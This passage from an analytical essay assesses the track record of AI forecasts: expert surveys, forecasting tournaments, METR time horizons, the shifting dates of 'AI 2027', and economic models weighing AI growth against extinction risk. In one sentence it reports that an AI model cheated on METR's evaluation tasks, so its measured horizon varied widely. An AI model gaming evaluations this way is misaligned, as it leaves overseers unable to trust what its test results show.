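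Other critics pointed to funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to participants to reduce bias. She may be right about motives, but researchers who share their funders' concerns could choose the same questions without trying to please anyone. The funding doesn't by itself make the survey faulty, but it is a reason to look for faults, and critics can do so because the questions and anonymised answers are public.

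Grace accepts Dietterich's remaining point, that most participants were guessing rather than carefully analysing the risk. She thinks the guesses are still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Researchers can also misdescribe the answers to their own questions. LEAP experts predicted a 23% vote share for the rapid scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported as a probability.

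Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Connacher Murphy, one of the survey paper's authors, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but the Institute had corrected the wording by 2 December.

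Two people with different beliefs could both have answered 23%. Suppose Dana gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. Her expected share is about 23% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%). Eli gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, so his expected share is also 23%.

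Correcting the paper did not fix the data. At least one panellist later said that he had misread the question and given his own probability, and others probably did the same. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

Bouchard's first complaint was that the "slow" scenario was so demanding that it might raise people's expectations. Murphy replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario. To find out whether the options influenced the answers, the Institute would have to offer another group a different set.

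The Institute wanted answers it could score, and people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Asking for both the vote share and the probability would have shown what the experts believed and how well they could predict one another.

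## How earlier predictions turned out

The oldest predictions about AI that can now be checked were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1985, when that deadline arrived, computers played good chess but could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to solve most of the problem of creating AI within a generation.

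Other researchers were more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll from the early 1970s of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 1% expected AI at adult human level in 10 years, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41% of respondents said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines would never do so.

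Müller and Bostrom invited roughly 550 people to take part in a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 did. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. No such machine existed in 2022, as most of the respondents had expected. Müller and Bostrom also noted that people tend to predict human-level AI in about 25 years, no matter when they are asked. In their survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 27 years away.

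### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a better test, because its participants gave probabilities for defined events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, four of them about AI systems' results on well-known tests. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

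| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four mistakes were related because better language models raised all four results, so anyone who underestimated the models was likely to be wrong every time.

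On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

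Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

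The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts a nuclear attack is right every year until one happens. The rules' success is a more useful guide for AI test scores, where anyone who expects progress to fall below its trend needs a reason.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but without that correlation the scores can't show whether the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction or the experts' higher ones are closer to the truth. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have said that AGI exists.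 The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### What a 2.3% forecast costs

The Brier score measures a forecast's error by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad. AI did reach it, so the result counts as 1 and their score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.955, where 1 is the worst possible score.

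| Forecast | Penalty if AI wins gold | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

People who believe an event has a 2.3% chance expect an average penalty of about 0.022. The superforecasters' actual penalty was more than 40 times that.

The experts scored better by 0.12. If AI had failed to win gold, they would have scored worse by only about 0.007, so the superforecasters would need about 17 similar questions on which nothing happened to make up for this one. Over a long series of such questions, 2.3% is the better forecast only if fewer than about one in eighteen of the events happen. It is reasonable to expect that of wars and epidemics, so forecasters can be badly wrong about AI and still score well overall.

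### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 who took part were mostly early in their careers and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
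|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
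| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were almost exactly right. Among the tests, forecasters were least accurate on hacking, where some ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. People who expected HLMI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

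The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was months old. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many of the forecasts would still have been too low with that starting figure, because they assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, reaching at most about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The forecasters had more faith in AI than almost any other group, but they underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

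They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to people without specialist training.

AI Digest has opened another survey for 2026, but nobody can score it until the year ends. Two narrower sets of forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

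### A Millennium problem in the first year

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline.

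If the Clay Institute's procedure confirms the result, a forecast of 60% will receive a Brier penalty of 0.16. An expert who said 30% will get 0.49, and one who said 81% will get less than 0.04. The panel would then have been right to put the probability above 50%, and its most optimistic members would have been the most accurate.

The timing was a much bigger surprise. A 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is 4 percentage points a year, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of that chance in the later years. These experts would probably have put the chance of a proof by the end of 2026 below one in ten.

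### How long a task AI can finish

METR's measure of progress, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and their times measure each task's difficulty. The AI agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster.

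When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying LEAP on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth that the experts expected by December had occurred within three weeks.

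The forecast by Cotra (2026), a METR employee, was little better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls predicting in January that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The horizon was about five hours at the time and about twelve by early March, when she considered her forecast much too conservative.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task AI can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon at 80% reliability has grown at that rate since May, it passed eight hours around October. The median LEAP expert had expected it to reach that length in 2030.

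These figures are less reliable than they look. In METR's report on them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that progress is also becoming harder to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more. The results also depend on how cheating is counted. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but it did not stand by any of these estimates.

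The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

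The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can score, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. At 80% success, the projected task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI found for the same models, and 41 times what Google found. Naam's figures put OpenAI's horizon on its own work at roughly 12 minutes. Part of the gap may be because staff sometimes give AI tasks that nobody could complete, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic. But Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six models on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects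 of an employee.

LEAP's experts and Cotra therefore underestimated the outcomes they had agreed to forecast, but a prediction that AI would still struggle with an ordinary week of office work would have been correct.

### The moving dates of "AI 2027"

Some forecasters have instead overestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress was faster than in earlier years, but not as fast as he had thought plausible.

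The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

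Their own dates have moved back and forth. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. By April he had moved the date to mid-2028 because new models had done better than he expected and the time horizon was doubling faster (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again but conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any would be enough.

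In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to their original year, 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they think a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, will probably arrive that year unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this they calculate that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

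Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

Forecasters should revise their predictions when new evidence arrives, and this group deserves credit for publishing its grades. Still, its central date moved by about two years in less than a year, from late 2029 in January to 2027 now. Anyone who took the earlier date as settled would have been misled, and the same could be true of the current one.

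### Jobs, cars and elections

Predictions about AI's effects on society have more often been too early. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many newspapers treated this as a forecast of unemployment, though they had only estimated which jobs machines might be able to do. Far fewer than 47% of jobs have disappeared since. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training radiologists and often can't find enough of them. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

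It is too early to judge more recent warnings. Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, or by about 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported in late 2025 that AI's overall effect on employment was still small, though some research linked AI to fewer entry-level hires in the occupations most exposed to it. A small overall effect can hide a serious problem for recent graduates.

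Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a forecast that was wrong mainly about the date. Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. Neither happened. Other companies' driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the median LEAP expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. A driverless taxi needs to handle nearly every journey, and the cars could handle most journeys years before anyone could trust them with the rest.

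Pessimistic predictions about elections also went further than what happened. In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. Meta, which owns Facebook, later said that AI material made up less than 1% of the false claims its fact-checkers found around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 political deepfakes and concluded that half were not meant to deceive.

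The warnings may have helped to prevent the harm, because they led officials and technology companies to prepare for deepfakes. Deepfakes have also hurt people in other ways, above all through fraud and fake sexual images. People correctly predicted that anyone would soon be able to fake a voice or a face, but they were wrong about who would suffer most.

### Test scores and consequences

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, while the best-known predictions about how quickly it would change society have mostly been exaggerated. The evidence for the underestimates is stronger because the tournament and AI Digest set their questions in advance and counted both failures and successes. The predictions about radiologists and a million robotaxis are remembered because they failed so badly, whereas a correct prediction in 2016 that radiologists would keep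 their jobs would have drawn little attention.

There is still good reason to expect both kinds of error. Test scores depend on the AI system and have tended to follow their trends. Employment also depends on managers, customers, regulators and the parts of a job that no test includes. Forecasters may see a model pass a professional exam and assume that the profession will change soon, or see that the profession hasn't changed and assume that the model is weak.

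Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because it is a social effect that even enthusiasts underestimated. But a firm can buy an AI subscription in minutes and use it alongside its existing methods, so spending can rise long before jobs disappear or productivity improves.

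## How much weight the predictions deserve

A forecaster's track record can show how far to trust their predictions of test scores or company revenue, but it is little help with extinction, which nobody has a record of forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base laws on anyone's estimate of that risk.

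### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that limit people's freedom because of such forecasts, for example by restricting the release of AI models for anyone to download. They don't object to people making the forecasts or to companies using them. They argue that a government owes the people disadvantaged by such a law a reason they could reasonably accept. A forecaster's estimate of 10% is a good reason only if the forecaster can explain it, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that.

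One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, shows that the choice of comparison can move the estimate from near 0%, based on the record of major inventions, to near 100%, based on the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species replaced its human-like ancestor.

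Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Carlsmith's premises show which questions to ask, but his answers are still judgements. Grey and Segerie find no standard method for calculating P(doom).

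That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely even among informed people. In the 2022 tournament, after months of debate, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, at least 100 times lower.

### Whether anyone could detect exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is right. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

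This estimate overstates the difficulty because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only about 800 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. A simpler check needs even fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happens, they are probably exaggerating, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see this result only 5% of the time.

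So people could find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this wouldn't prove that the same person exaggerates the risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Some scoring rules also set an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to choose a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor pay less attention to reasons for underestimating the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

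### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that people should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien ship 100 miles long approaching Earth. People would have no data on such visits, but they wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless.

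Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite make this mistake, since they don't infer that the risk is low. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

A decision not to act also depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance without it is above 0.2%. An official who accepts these figures and still rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, even if she never estimates it. She could consistently reject the rule for other reasons, for example because it violates a right.

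Stating predictions as numbers also makes it easier to find mistakes in them. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if such an attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't seem to have noticed, but readers can check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

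Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. This is good advice, but a policy that is worthwhile when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 10%. Their argument is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, or to ban a technology because of that figure alone, but it doesn't justify planning as if the figure were zero.

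### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. An official who wants a single number could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is about 0.05, which converts back to a probability of 4.8%.

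| Method | Result | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% | If the highest answer were 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2% | 19.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 1.2% | 9.6% |

The mean is right if each expert relies on a different theory, exactly one theory is correct and the official has no idea which. It also suits decisions about costs and benefits, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But it can give a careless answer too much influence. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that defends the mean, imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the other says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying.

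The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the experts have weighed much the same evidence and anyone who gives an extreme answer has a good reason for it. Another commenter reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, this method and the median consistently beat the mean on yes-or-no questions. Forecasters find out the answers to those questions, so they learn when their extreme figures are wrong. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.0001% may be guessing, and in the example that one guess cuts the result by three-quarters.

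The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or insincere, though it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. All three methods fail when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each has found evidence of three to one against the event, so the combined odds are nine to one against, or a 10% chance, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

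Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If 100 forecasters each make an independent error of about 10 percentage points, the error in their average will be about 1 point. If they also all overestimate by 10 points because they have read the same misleading book, the average will be about 10 points too high, however many such forecasters are asked.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and argues that the mean is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He stresses that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is true, the overall risk could still be worrying. If there is a 90% chance that AI is harmless and a 10% chance that it carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, we probably live in the harmless world, but the overall chance of catastrophe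 is 5%.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Even a perfectly reliable probability of extinction wouldn't be enough to decide whether to build advanced AI, because the same AI might make people much richer and healthier. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs the risk against these benefits in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a leading economics journal published in 2024.

In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

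v(c) = g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10. People should then use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

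How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. In that case, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction over that period.

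If γ is 2 and present consumption is set to 1, Jones's formula for well-being becomes 7 − 1/c, so people today are at 6 and infinite wealth would take them only to 7. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

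His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people first use the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept if, without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
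| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their value has no upper limit, unlike the value of money. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people might accept considerable risk for that.

These limits are so close to the survey results that small choices matter. The median AI researcher's 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment is almost exactly the limit for 10% growth when γ is 2. The mean of 16.2% is more than three times that limit, but well below the limit if AI also halves the death rate. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI progress is rapid. At that growth rate, with γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, the acceptable risk in Jones's formula falls to about 2%.

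Jones himself points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which is a weakness because many people think extinction is worse. And if future people count for almost as much as present ones and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. Hardly anyone would take that gamble, which is a good reason not to rely on the model in extreme cases.

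The model's single decision-maker is another problem. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they might accept a risk of extinction that rich people would refuse, but nobody can expose one group to that risk without the other. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of waiting until AI is safer. In his corrected calculations, pausing first is best in some cases.

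### How much to spend on safety

If people are going to build advanced AI anyway, they can pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output when they faced a roughly 0.3% risk of death. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

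How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes a 1% risk that will strike, if at all, in ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Counting only the lives of people alive today, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them, mainly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

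The effect of the money is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, notes that people who work on reducing the risk often accuse one another of increasing it. 15.8% of US output is more than $4 trillion a year, and no one has a list of safety projects that could usefully spend that much.

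Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's figures with what governments spend on a similar danger. She generously puts US spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion, and estimates that it lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. This implies that the government valued each life at about $750,000, a tenth of the figure Jones would use. The comparison suggests that governments won't spend what Jones recommends, though he may still be right that they should, since they may be neglecting asteroids too. One reason they may not is that every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, so each is tempted to let others pay. A country could even speed up its own AI development while its rivals hold back.

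### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Jones's approach multiplies the probability of a disaster by the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], and notes that the formula doesn't determine how much humanity's future is worth. If someone sets that value high enough, even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion trillion future lives. Lowering its chance by one in a billion billion would then be worth a million lives, and a government could justify almost any sacrifice to achieve that reduction.

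Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. One problem with such arguments is that they work equally well in the opposite direction. Halting AI might have a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of preventing an invention that would have saved humanity from another threat.

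In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving future generations out of their argument. They accept that arguments from the far future would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments therefore can't use them. But they show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

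Counting only people alive today limits the possible loss. A one-in-a-million risk to 340 million Americans amounts to 340 expected deaths, so at $10 million a life, removing it would be worth $3.4 billion. That would pay for a serious research programme but wouldn't justify shutting down an industry. At 1%, the same calculation gives $34 trillion. A 1% risk is not Pascalian, since people insure their houses against smaller risks of fire. The main difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor began with, is that nobody can show whether 1% or one in a million is closer to the truth.

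### Who gains from a prediction

AI companies can profit from hopeful predictions, because investors pay for future growth. They can also profit from alarming ones, since a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, and large companies can afford to follow safety rules that would ruin small ones. But alarm can also hurt them, because it encourages lawsuits and government limits on what they may sell.

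Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, observe that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25% and continue to build AI. The three men may not believe the figures, or they may believe them and think that less careful people would build it if they stopped. Outsiders can't tell which, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

Critics and campaigners have interests as well. Campaign groups raise money by warning of disaster, and safety researchers' jobs depend on people taking the danger seriously. Companies that give their models away gain if governments dismiss that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and its readers expect scepticism from them.

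People who profit from a prediction can still be right. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger is real. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests that he is sincere. But he was presumably just as sincere when he made his mistaken prediction about radiologists, so his sacrifice doesn't show that he is right about AI's dangers. A speaker's interests matter most when listeners can't check the evidence, as when a company describes progress inside its own laboratory. If the evidence is public, it is better to examine it than to guess at motives.

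### Five questions to ask of any claim

1. What exactly is supposed to happen?
2. By when?
3. On what condition?
4. How have the speaker's earlier predictions turned out?
5. What would count against the claim?

A precise forecast isn't always useful. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by results on graduate exams.

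Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. This prediction can be compared with the unemployment rate the US government publishes every month, and its deadline falls in 2030. But the rate has already reached 10% twice this century for reasons unrelated to AI, after the financial crisis and during the pandemic, so a fair test would also need evidence that AI was the cause. The rate could also fail to reflect the harm, since it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

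The condition is less clear. Amodei presumably meant that this could happen if AI keeps improving and governments do little about it. If governments do act, he could use that to excuse a failed prediction. His record is mixed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That wasn't true of software in general six months later, though by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's own code. He may be right about where AI is heading but expect it too soon, particularly as other companies adopt AI more slowly than Anthropic does.

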